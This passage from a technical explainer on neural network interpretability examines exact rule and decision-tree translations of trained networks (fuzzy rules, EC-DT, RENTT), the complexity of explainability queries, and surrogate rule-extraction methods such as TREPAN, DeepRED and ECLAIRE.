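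Exactly one rule fires for any case that is not on the boundary, and that rule gives the network's answer. Mantas and colleagues write that although this rule base has the same output as the network, "the interpretability has not been improved".

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, but its proof uses only the sign of h(x). The proof also works if h is a network with a hundred layers, a support vector machine or a formula made up at random. So every two-class model that works by scoring cases has an exact equivalent with two rules, each with a single condition. If an exact set of rules were enough to stop a model from being a black box, none of these models would be black boxes.

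The fuzzy translations do more than the trivial version in the content of their conditions. They break h(x) into parts, and in the i-or version each condition involves only one input. But the trivial version also has an equivalence proof and a small number of rules, so neither of these sets the fuzzy translations apart.

### Rules about similarity

Mantas and colleagues started from the two-rule form and tried to make its conditions readable. They added a constant 1 to each case's inputs to account for the biases, treated the result as a vector, and divided it by its length. A hidden neuron's weighted sum then equals the length of its weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the input vector. The cosine, a common measure of similarity in document search, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

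Each condition therefore compares the whole case with one neuron's weight vector. The conditions combine through the same formula as i-or, which the paper calls the symmetric sum. The rules also replace the sharp step between yes and no with a steep sigmoid, so their output is not exactly 1 or −1, but it always has the correct sign.

They applied the method to records of 768 people, each with eight measurements, to predict diabetes. A network with two hidden neurons was right on 77.60% of the 576 training cases and 80.21% of the 192 test cases. In rough terms, the extracted rules are:

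- If the case is similar to w₁ and not similar to w₂, then diabetes.
- Otherwise, no diabetes.

To interpret this medically, Mantas and colleagues looked at the weights. The vector w₁ has distinctively large weights for glucose (12.8), body mass index (9.3) and a family-history score (5.8), so they treat it as a prototype of diabetes. They treat w₂, marked by high insulin and low age, as a prototype of its absence. They call these findings "intuitively correct".

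This is the most useful description of a network in any of the fuzzy examples. It is short and in medical terms, and a doctor could dispute it, for instance by pointing out that the insulin resistance behind most diabetes tends to raise insulin at first. However, the description is not in the rules, which refer only to w₁ and w₂. The medical content comes from reading the weight vectors, a step the paper acknowledges is necessary. The paper's other example is similar. It is a network that outputs 1 when two inputs, each 1 or −1, are different. Mantas and colleagues correctly conclude that the output is −1 except when x₁ is approximately equal to −x₂, by noticing that the two weight vectors differ only in their last component.

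The description also leaves out how much each neuron adds to the network's output, and the wording of the full rules is an unreliable guide to these amounts. The diabetes rule has the condition that similarity to w₁ is "approximately larger" than −0.2. If someone's similarity to w₁ is −0.1 and they are not at all similar to w₂, the rule's wording suggests diabetes, because −0.1 is larger than −0.2. But the first neuron adds only 0.19 to the output and the bias subtracts 0.5, so the network predicts no diabetes. When the second neuron adds nothing, similarity to w₁ has to reach about −0.05 for the network to predict diabetes.

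The figure of −0.2 arises because Mantas and colleagues chose to label each fuzzy set by the point where the degree is 0.75 and to set the steepness of the sigmoid to 50. With a steepness of 500, the label would be −0.3, but every patient's predicted class would stay the same.

"High glucose" in the rules also differs somewhat from what a doctor would assume it means, because the glucose value depends on the other seven measurements too. The method treats each case's eight measurements as a vector and divides them by its length. A rise in someone's blood pressure can therefore lower their glucose value in the rules, even if their measured glucose hasn't changed.

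### What the number of rules measures

Mantas and colleagues compare their rules with the earlier translations by counting rules and conditions. The table applies their counts, and those of the trivial version, to a network the size of the diabetes network. It leaves out the parts that stand for biases.

| Translation | Rules | Conditions per rule | What a condition refers to | Rules with 30 hidden neurons |
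|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-permutations | 4 | 2 | a weighted sum of 8 inputs | 1,073,741,824 |
| i-or | 2 | 8 | one input | 30 |
| Similarity | 2 | 2 | 8 inputs compared with a weight vector | 2 |
| Sign of h(x) | 2 | 1 | the network's whole output | 2 |

The trivial version wins by this measure because it puts all the complexity inside one condition. Working out the output from any of the four generally requires the same 21 numbers, which determine the function: 16 input weights, 2 hidden biases, 2 output weights and 1 output bias. The translations distribute these numbers differently among thresholds, consequents and the definitions of terms. *A New Data Mining Scheme Using Artificial Neural Networks* lists as an advantage of its extracted rules that they "do not involve any weight values", but it reports that those rules match the network's accuracy, not that they reproduce its every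 output.

Counting rules is a useful way to compare readability when the rules use the same terms. Five rules about age and prior offences are easier to use than fifty. A count can also show that a rule base is too large to read, as a billion rules would be regardless of their content. But a low count is not evidence of readability until someone has checked what the conditions refer to.

The number of rules also doesn't show how many cases each rule covers. *Logical rules extracted from data*, an online collection of results, describes a data set on which the decision-tree program C4.5 produced three rules with 91.5% accuracy. C4.5 could also produce seven rules with 97.2% accuracy, but the collection dismisses this as strong overfitting because individual rules covered only one or two cases.

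### Constraints on readable rules

People who design fuzzy systems for human readers usually limit each input in advance to a few terms, such as "low", "medium" and "high". The terms should be clearly distinct and keep their order, so that a higher value never counts as more "low" than a smaller one. Every value in the input's range should clearly belong to at least one term, and the rules should be short. *Introducing ProsperNN*, which describes a software package for forecasting, follows this approach by giving each input three membership functions and limiting the conclusions to "negative", "zero" and "positive".

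The i-or rules break most of these constraints. Each input has as many terms as there are hidden neurons, and nothing keeps the terms distinct. For example, weights of 2 and 2.1 produce "greater than approximately 1.1" and "greater than approximately 1.05". The terms can also be out of order. Weights of 2 and 0.5 produce "greater than approximately 1.1" and "greater than approximately 4.4", and any number should fit the first description at least as well as the second. Yet −1 fits the first to degree 0.12 and the second to degree 0.38. Neither term describes −1 well, so the terms do not cover the input's full range. Each rule also has a condition for every input.

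Designers can simplify such a vocabulary. In *Simplification of Fuzzy-Neural Systems Using Similarity Analysis*, Chao, Chen and Teng measure how similar fuzzy sets are, merge similar ones and remove redundant rules. But when the rules were extracted from a network, merging sets that are not identical generally changes the output, so the more readable rules become a surrogate for the network.

Rules can be hard to read even when their terms are plain, including in systems that researchers build to be fuzzy from the start. *An intelligent Bayesian hybrid approach to help autism diagnosis* reduced 200 rules to 17 and used terms such as "yes", "no" and "very young", but one of the rules it prints has at least 15 conditions. *An Explainable Evolving Fuzzy Neural Network to Predict the k Barriers* predicts how many barriers of sensors a surveillance network can form. One of its rules has four simple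 conditions, such as "area is high", and gives a consequent of −1971.89 barriers. This is an impossible count, and it makes sense only in combination with the other rule, whose consequent is 2061.66.

Kolman and Margaliot's rule base, by contrast, meets the constraints on terms almost perfectly. Its two terms, "positive" and "negative", are distinct, keep their order and cover every value. The rules are also short when the network has two or three hidden neurons. But the constraints were designed for inputs like temperature and age, which already mean something to the reader, and meeting them doesn't make rules understandable when the inputs are weighted sums.

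## How can a network be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, and what does the tree cost?

The i-or rules and the all-permutations rule base describe networks with smooth activation functions. ReLU networks have a different exact equivalent, a decision tree, because each ReLU neuron has only two modes. It outputs zero when its weighted sum is zero or less, and otherwise it passes the sum on unchanged. The tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests to determine which mode each neuron is in.

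### Linear regions

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons that computes

y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂.

The first neuron is on when s is above 0, and the second is on when s is above 1. The list of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input is its activation pattern. Two neurons allow four patterns on paper:

| First neuron | Second neuron | When it occurs | Output y |
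|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < s ≤ 1 | s |
| on | on | s > 1 | s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s |
| off | on | never | – |

The last pattern never occurs, because no sum is both at most 0 and above 1. In each of the other patterns, every ReLU either outputs 0 or passes its input through unchanged, so the network reduces to a single linear formula. A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern.

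The equivalent tree tests the neurons in turn. Its root tests whether x₁ + x₂ is above 0. If not, the output is 0. If so, a second node tests whether x₁ + x₂ is above 1. The leaf for "no" holds the formula x₁ + x₂, and the leaf for "yes" holds 2 − x₁ − x₂. For the inputs 0.9 and 0.6, both answers are yes and the leaf gives 0.5. The network gives 1.5 − 2 × 0.5, which is also 0.5. The tree and the network agree for every other pair of inputs too.

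Both tests are oblique, meaning each tests a weighted sum of several inputs. In a survey of models that combine networks and trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) contrast these with the axis-aligned tests of ordinary trees, which compare one input with a threshold ("is age below 24?"). No finite ordinary tree can match this network on all real inputs, because its horizontal and vertical steps can only approximate the slanted boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1.

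In a deeper network, the test for a later neuron depends on the branch. Suppose a second layer contains the neuron ReLU(y − 0.5). On the branch where s ≤ 0, y is 0 and the neuron is always off, so the tree needs no test there. Where s is between 0 and 1, y equals s and the neuron is on if s is above 0.5. Where s is above 1, y equals 2 − s and the neuron is on if s is below 1.5. This neuron therefore adds two different tests, and the tree now has five leaves out of eight conceivable on-off patterns. To find such tests in general, a program sets the outgoing weights of each switched-off neuron to zero and then multiplies the network's weight matrices together. This gives weights that apply directly to the original inputs.

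### Which networks have an exact tree

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned this idea into an algorithm for ReLU classifiers called EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree). Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, claimed more broadly that any network with any activation function has an equivalent tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) then gave a formal theorem that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, that gives the same output as the network for every real input.

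The construction also works for most standard designs. A convolutional layer, which slides the same small set of weights across an image, still computes weighted sums. A skip connection adds an earlier layer's values to a later layer's, which keeps the network linear within a region. A recurrent network runs for a fixed number of steps, so the tree tests each neuron once per step.

Aytekin's claim to cover "any activation function" relies on treating a smooth curve such as tanh as a function with infinitely many linear pieces, so a single neuron gives a node with infinitely many branches. Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result". A sigmoid network therefore has no exact finite tree of this kind, although it does have an exact equivalent in i-or rules. A ReLU network has an exact finite tree but no exact equivalent in i-or rules. Replacing the smooth curve with a few straight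 segments gives a finite tree, but that tree is a surrogate. A sigmoid used only in the output layer still allows an exact finite tree, because each leaf can apply the sigmoid to the result of its formula.

Aytekin's smallest example shows how informative such a tree can be. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons learned to compute x² from 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its four hidden neurons give 16 leaves, but 11 of them are impossible to reach or redundant. For instance, once x is below −1.16, testing whether it is below 0.32 is pointless. The remaining five leaves describe the network completely:

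| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin points out that the ranges are asymmetric, so the network has not learned the symmetry of x². The outer two ranges have no end, so the error keeps growing outside the training data. At x = 10, for example, the network outputs about 32 instead of 100. The network also makes an error within the training range, where it outputs about −0.23 at x = 0.11, although no square is negative. Anyone can find these flaws by hand from the table.

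They depend on having only one input, because every test then compares x with a number. Aytekin's second example has two inputs and separates two interlocking half-moons of points. Its tests are like "−0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 is positive", and the tree stores 39 numbers where the network stores 15. But the tree needs less arithmetic per case, about 8 multiplications and additions instead of 25, because it follows only one path. Aytekin could still interpret the tree, but mainly by drawing the regions on a plane. The drawing showed, among other things, that some regions contained no training data.

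### How many leaves

If every pattern were possible, each hidden neuron would double the number of leaves, giving 2ᵐ leaves for m neurons. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 neurons would produce 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion.

Geometry often keeps the number lower. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. Two lines can divide a plane into four regions. A third line crosses the other two at no more than two points, so it passes through at most three of the four regions and splits each in half. That makes seven regions, not eight. In general, m neurons in one layer with n inputs produce at most

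1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of m. For 12 neurons, this gives 13 regions with one input, 79 with two, 299 with three and 794 with four. The count reaches 2¹² = 4,096 only when there are at least 12 inputs. In the network at the start of this section, the two boundaries are parallel, so it has three regions and not the four that two lines allow.

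Arranging the neurons in several layers changes the bound. With four inputs, a first layer of eight neurons gives at most 163 regions. A second layer of four neurons can add four boundaries within each region, splitting it into up to 16 parts, for a maximum of 2,608 regions.

Depth can also make the number of regions grow much faster. The function 2 ReLU(s) − 4 ReLU(s − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as s goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. Ten copies in a row use 20 neurons and give 512 peaks, or 1,024 linear pieces. A single layer of 20 neurons with one input can produce at most 21 pieces.

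Trained networks usually fall well short of the maximum. Nguyen and colleagues ran EC-DT on networks trained for 20 problems. Each network had two hidden layers of five neurons, which gives 1,024 conceivable patterns. The trees matched the networks on all test cases. After the program discarded contradictory rules and pruned the trees, the average number of rules ranged from 10, for a thyroid data set, to 282, for a network that steers a simulated sheepdog. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) also seeks trees that are both compact and equivalent, for ReLU networks used as controllers.

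But even a short list of exact rules can be hard to read. One of the networks in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues judges from the red, green and blue values of a pixel whether it shows human skin. Such networks gave about 29 rules on average. The single rule that they print has 11 conditions, the first of which is

−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23.

Every condition involves all three colours. Writing out this one rule takes 44 numbers, while the entire network has only 56. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are less interpretable than those of an ordinary tree, and suggest drawing them instead. If red is fixed at 255, the rule becomes a polygon on a chart of blue against green. This works well for three inputs, but nobody can draw a region in thirty dimensions.

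EC-DT's running time also grew rapidly with network size. On a particle physics data set, building the tree took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 hidden neurons, 34 minutes for one with 20 and 24 days for one with 30. Every ten additional neurons multiplied the time by about 1,000, close to the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by which they multiply the number of patterns.

Building the tree is hard because it must describe what the network does on every input, but explaining a single decision does not require the tree. A program can run the network on the one input, note which neurons are on, and write down the conditions and formula for its path. EC-DT did this in 0.0035 seconds on average.

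### RENTT

Five years later, Monke, Fresz and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the growth in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), builds only the branches that occur in a given data set. It works layer by layer:

1. Run every case in the data set through the layer and record which neurons are on.
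2. Collect the distinct activation patterns that have occurred so far.
3. For each of these patterns, compute the weights that apply directly to the original inputs.
4. Add a node to the tree for that pattern, with those weights as its test, and go on to the next layer.

After the last hidden layer, the weights give the leaf's linear formula. The table shows results for five classification tasks, including the iris and forest-cover trees mentioned earlier.

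| Task | Cases | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Accuracy of both | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 8 and 4 | 77% | 114 |
| Wine quality | 178 | 13 | 8 and 4 | 92% | 68 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 8 and 4 | 75% | 169 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 6 | 8 and 4 | 94% | 398 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 54 | 64 and 32 | 88% | 7,638,684 |

A full tree for 12 neurons would have 4,096 leaves, and one for 96 neurons would have about 8 × 10²⁸. RENTT's trees are much smaller because they cannot have more leaves than the data set has cases. Even so, the forest tree has about 13 nodes per record in the data.

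The trees can also be much larger than the function requires. Monke and colleagues trained a network with 8 and 4 hidden neurons to compute the linear function 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, and the tree had 48 nodes. The tree describes the network, including any neurons that switch on and off with little effect on the result. In other cases, the tree for a non-linear network was linear, which Monke and colleagues take as a sign that the network may have been too complex for its data.

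RENTT's measured running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5. By extrapolation, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes but need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. These figures apply to data sets with at most 1,728 cases. The paper describes how to handle convolutional and recurrent networks, but the software covers only fully connected ones.

### What "exact" means after pruning

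Leaving out branches limits the inputs for which the tree is equivalent to the network. If s is between 0.2 and 0.9 in every training case for the earlier network y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), RENTT would build a single path ending in the formula y = s. That formula is exact for all inputs with s between 0 and 1. For an input with s = 1.5, the network outputs 0.5, but the tree has no branch for that input, and applying its only formula would give 1.5.

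Monke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If a new case produces an activation pattern that did not occur before, the program needs the original network to add the missing branch. The network therefore has to stay in use alongside the tree that was supposed to make it transparent. They mention a safer alternative, removing only the patterns that no input could produce, but this would take far more time and memory.

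The matching accuracies in the table are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to its description, the algorithm uses training data, but the discussion of its limitations refers to training and test data. If RENTT used the test cases to build the tree, the tree would have a branch for each of them, so its accuracy on them does not show how often a new case would have no matching branch. A better measure would be the share of new cases with unfamiliar patterns, which could be large for a network with 96 hidden neurons and 54 inputs.

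### From trees to feature importance

Monke and colleagues write that these trees are "too complex to understand" because each test involves many inputs, and that the trees need to be simplified further. They therefore use the leaves to calculate feature importance, a number for each input that shows how much it matters.

They distinguish two such numbers, an input's effect and its contribution. The effect is the input's weight in the leaf's formula, which gives the change in output per unit of change in the input. The contribution is that weight multiplied by the input's value. In our example, the inputs 0.9 and 0.6 lead to the leaf with the formula 2 − x₁ − x₂. Both effects are −1, and the contributions are −0.9 and −0.6. Adding the contributions to the constant 2 gives the output, 0.5.

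These numbers describe the network correctly within one region, but a neighbouring region can have different numbers. For the inputs 0.3 and 0.2, both effects are +1. To summarize the whole network, Monke and colleagues average the effects over all regions in the tree, giving every region equal weight regardless of how many cases fall into it. In our example the effects are 0, 1 and −1, so each input's average effect is zero, even though the output depends only on these inputs. Their average contribution avoids this cancellation by ignoring signs, which they report separately. Neither average determines the output, so neither is an exact equivalent of the network.

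The paper treats RENTT's values as the ground truth and finds that established methods give different ones. On its regression data sets, for example, importance scores from LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, differ from RENTT's by more than 150% of their typical size. But some of this gap comes from a difference in definitions. For a network that computes the absolute value of x, SHAP's scores follow the same pattern as RENTT's after correcting for a different starting point, 0.5 instead of 0. Anyone with white-box access can also calculate the effects for one case without a tree, because they are the gradient of the network's output before any final activation function.

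### Questions about a model

Even if nobody reads the whole tree, it might still be useful if a computer can use it to answer questions about the network. Monke and colleagues suggest a few questions, such as what would have to change to get a different outcome and how close a case is to the edge of its region, but they leave these for future work.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard such questions are for different kinds of models. In their setting, all inputs and outputs are yes or no. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: having a job, having savings and having a guarantor. An applicant with a job but no savings or guarantor gets a refusal. Barceló and colleagues study four questions, which they call explainability queries:

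- **Smallest change:** How few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? Here the answer is one, since either savings or a guarantor would be enough.
- **Checking a sufficient reason:** Do certain facts about the applicant settle the decision, whatever the other inputs are? "No savings and no guarantor" does, because a job alone is never enough.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? In this case it has two members, since neither fact is enough by itself.
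- **Counting completions:** If only some inputs are known, how many of the possible cases does the model approve? Of the four possible applicants with a job, it approves three.

Their results are as follows.

| Query | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
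| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a computer can usually handle large models. For NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. #P-complete problems require counting all the solutions, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. Most researchers believe that none of these have fast general solutions, but no one has proved it.

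A program can easily find the smallest change that would reverse a tree's decision by working upwards from the leaves. It gives 0 to each leaf with the opposite decision and infinity to each leaf with the same decision. At each node above, it adds 1 to the number from the branch that the applicant's answer does not lead to, then keeps the lower of the two branches' numbers. The number at the root is the fewest answers that must change. In a linear model, the program can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the current decision and reverse the strongest ones first.

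Networks are harder to analyze because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂", and every other formula can be built from these two. Questions about networks therefore include notoriously difficult ones, such as whether any combination of inputs makes a formula true.

Barceló and colleagues conclude that trees and linear models are both more interpretable than networks in this sense, although counting is no easier with linear models than with networks. Neither trees nor linear models are clearly more interpretable than the other, because linear models make it easier to find the smallest sufficient reason and trees make it easier to count. They also show, under a further assumption about complexity, that finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones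 with 6.

They do not present this as the right definition of interpretability. It concerns the worst case, and real models may be easier. It also measures how much work a computer does to find an answer, not whether a person can understand it. For a linear model, a smallest sufficient reason that lists 200 facts may be quick to compute but explain little to the applicant.

### Where the difficulty goes

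These results do not show that converting a network into a tree makes the questions easy, partly because the trees of Barceló and colleagues test a single yes-or-no input at each node, while RENTT's trees use oblique tests. A tree with one oblique test is a linear model, so counting is already #P-complete for it. Two oblique tests on one path can require a sum to be at least 100 and at most 100. Deciding whether any case reaches the leaf then means deciding whether some of the weights add up to exactly 100, which is an NP-complete problem. If the inputs can be any real numbers, a program can quickly check whether a leaf is reachable, but it may have to check every leaf.

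Using ordinary tests instead can make the tree enormous. When its inputs are 0 or 1 and s is their sum, the network ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With more neurons of the same kind, we can build a network that outputs 1 whenever an odd number of its inputs are 1. For 30 inputs, this network needs 30 neurons, and an oblique tree that tests only the sum needs 31 leaves. A tree with ordinary tests has to test all 30 inputs on every path, because changing any one of them reverses the answer, so it has 2³⁰ leaves, more than a billion.

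"Polynomial" in the table means polynomial in the size of the tree, so a fast method applied to this tree takes about a billion steps, which is no better than trying all the inputs. Unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, any method of translating networks into equivalent ordinary trees must take a long time for some networks. If a program could translate every network quickly, people could use the resulting tree to find the smallest change for the network quickly, which would solve an NP-complete problem. The translation may still be worthwhile when the tree is small, because people can build it once and use it to answer many questions.

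*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) builds each path through a tree from the pieces of information that a network's inputs encode, together with the resulting decision. This keeps the terms readable because each step has a meaning, but the number of possible paths can still grow with the number of combinations of input values.

Conversely, a tree can be rewritten as a network of about the same size. Li and colleagues describe a method from the early 1990s, the entropy net, that uses one neuron for each test in the tree, one for each leaf and one for each class. A leaf neuron, in the second layer, fires if all the conditions on the path to that leaf hold, and a class neuron, in the third, fires if any leaf neuron of that class does. But a tree cannot always express what a network can at a similar size, and the network's compactness is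 part of what makes it hard to interpret.

### Ensembles, lists and sets of rules

The same difficulty arises for models made entirely of readable parts. A random forest, for example, is an ensemble, or group, of decision trees that vote on the answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines how the number, size and type of an ensemble's members affect how hard it is to explain. Explanation can be intractable even if every member is tiny, because each tree can check one part of a long logical formula and the vote can combine the results.

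Limiting the number of members helps if they are trees, because a program can merge them by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then repeating this with each remaining tree. Two trees with 100 leaves each become one tree with up to 10,000 leaves, and ten such trees could require 10²⁰. With linear models, even two members can make explanation intractable, because together they can encode the problem of finding weights that add up to exactly 100.

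*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) compares trees with two other kinds of rule-based model, decision lists and decision sets. In a decision list, such as Rudin's rules for predicting arrest, the first rule that applies determines the result. In a decision set, the rules have no order, and a case gets one class if any rule applies and a default class otherwise.

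People often find such rules more natural than a tree, but some questions about them are harder to answer, such as whether a model gives everyone the same answer. If a tree tests no input twice on a path, we can tell by looking at its leaves. For a decision set, we have to check whether the rules together cover every possible case. This may mean searching through a huge number of combinations, because the rules can overlap in complicated ways. Ordyniak and colleagues trace many of their hardness results to this problem.

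The smallest change that would alter the prediction is easy to find in a tree, but it is also hard to find for lists and sets, even when only a few inputs may change. A program can always try every combination, but with 100 inputs there are 161,700 ways to change three and about 1.2 billion ways to change six. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method can avoid this kind of growth in general. They also look for limits that make the questions manageable, such as a small number of rules. Rudin's list has three rules and a default, so a defendant can work out by hand which changes would alter the prediction.

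## What is lost when simpler rules only approximate the network?

Exact translations of trained networks are rarely as short as Rudin's list for predicting arrest. Most people who extract rules therefore settle for a surrogate, accepting that its rules are sometimes wrong about the network in the hope that they will be short enough to read. How much these errors matter depends on which cases the rules get wrong, and the usual measure, fidelity, does not record that.

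### Reading the weights or querying the network

In their 1995 survey, Andrews and colleagues classified rule-extraction methods by how much of the network they use, and researchers still follow this scheme. Decompositional methods derive rules from the weights or activations of the neurons and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, submitting inputs and learning rules from the outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two, for instance by using the weights to find which inputs matter and then querying the network on those.

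*Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) presents an algorithm that turns a neuron's weights into rules. For example, if a neuron with six yes-or-no inputs fires when 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.1x₄ + 0.1x₅ + 0.1x₆ is at least 1, the algorithm extracts the exact rule "x₁ and x₂ and at least one of the other four". With less regular weights, an exact rule can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and combining the rules of several layers makes this worse. The paper therefore also extracts probabilistic rules, which can be concise but are usually inexact.

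A pedagogical method needs only black-box access, so it works on a network of any design and on other opaque models. But its rules may not reflect what the individual neurons do, as Liu and colleagues point out.

The four criteria for judging extracted rules also come from the survey. One of them is consistency, which means that if the network is retrained from different starting weights, the rules extracted from it classify new cases the same way as the first set, even if the two sets look different.

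### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

TREPAN, the pedagogical method of Craven and Shavlik, builds its tree as follows:

1. Ask the network to classify all the training examples, and put them in a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a split could raise fidelity most. The score is the share of cases that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
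3. Invent extra cases that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 cases, and ask the network to classify them.
4. Choose the test that best separates the classes, and try to improve it by adding conditions.
5. Stop splitting a leaf once it is 95% certain that at least 95% of its cases belong to one class. Stop altogether at 15 internal nodes.

For example, a leaf that receives 40% of cases and misclassifies 10% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 5% of cases and misclassifies half of them scores 0.025, so TREPAN splits the first leaf.

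Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as the tree grows. If a program starts with 303 heart patients, after four even splits each branch has only about 19 left, too few to choose a good test. TREPAN avoids this by inventing enough cases to have at least 1,000 at every split.

The tests can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". The rule of the lender who approves anyone with at least two of a job, savings and a guarantor takes one such test, whereas an ordinary tree needs five tests. For "at least 5 of 10", an ordinary tree needs 461.

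| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Internal nodes (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

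C4.5 learned its trees directly from the data, without a network. TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks, so training a network first was worthwhile even for someone who only wanted a good tree. They also had fewer nodes, but a node that tests whether at least 5 of 10 conditions hold takes longer to read than one that tests a single input. TREPAN's protein-coding tree had 36 conditions in total, compared with 155 in C4.5's, but its heart tree had 20.8, compared with 17.5.

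*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) later applied TREPAN to a network that predicted exchange rates and one that controlled lifts. *Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks* (Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec, 1999) presented a version of TREPAN that grows fuzzy trees.

One weakness of TREPAN is that when it invents a case, it draws each input separately from the values in the training data. Only the tests on the path through the tree limit which values can occur together, so it could invent a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Part of the tree may then describe how the network responds to impossible cases.

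### DeepRED and ECLAIRE: working through the layers

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended a decompositional method for networks with one hidden layer to deeper ones. It starts at the output, using C4.5 to learn rules that predict the class from the values of the last hidden layer, such as "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1".

DeepRED then learns rules to predict each condition in these rules. For the condition h₂ > 0.5, it records whether each training example meets the condition, then uses C4.5 to learn rules that predict this from the previous layer. It repeats this process layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. It then substitutes the rules into one another until only conditions on the inputs remain, and deletes impossible combinations such as "x₁ < 0.1 and x₁ > 0.2".

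The substitution can take a lot of time and memory. If a rule has three conditions and there are ten ways to satisfy each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to satisfy the rule, and further layers can multiply this again. Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks with 15 to 70 hidden neurons. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. For a network that recognizes a handwritten 1 from 784 pixels, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and in all 4 the program had first removed unimportant pixels.

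DeepRED's best result came from a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand to detect whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED produced rules that were also correct for the other 106. C4.5, which used only the network's outputs and not its internals, did no better than guessing. Looking inside the network clearly helped, but the result was 128 rules with eight conditions each. The rules have perfect fidelity, yet a reader could easily go through all 1,024 conditions without noticing that they test whether the number of 1s is odd. On another task, which suited ordinary decision trees, C4.5's rules were shorter and more faithful than DeepRED's.

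Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE:

1. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that predict the network's final answer from the values in that layer.
2. For each of these rules, record which training examples satisfy its whole antecedent, and learn rules that predict this directly from the inputs.
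3. Give the new rules the original rule's class, and pool the rules from all the layers. The rules that apply to a new case then vote on its class.

ECLAIRE replaces an antecedent as a whole rather than condition by condition, so rule counts add instead of multiplying. The table compares it with an updated version of DeepRED and a purely pedagogical method, in which C5.0, the successor to C4.5, learns from the network's outputs. Each entry gives fidelity and the number of rules, averaged over five splits of the data.

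| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | ECLAIRE | DeepRED | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two relevant inputs of ten | 64, 32, 16 | 91.4%, 87 | 88.1%, 9,150 | 53.0%, 1 |
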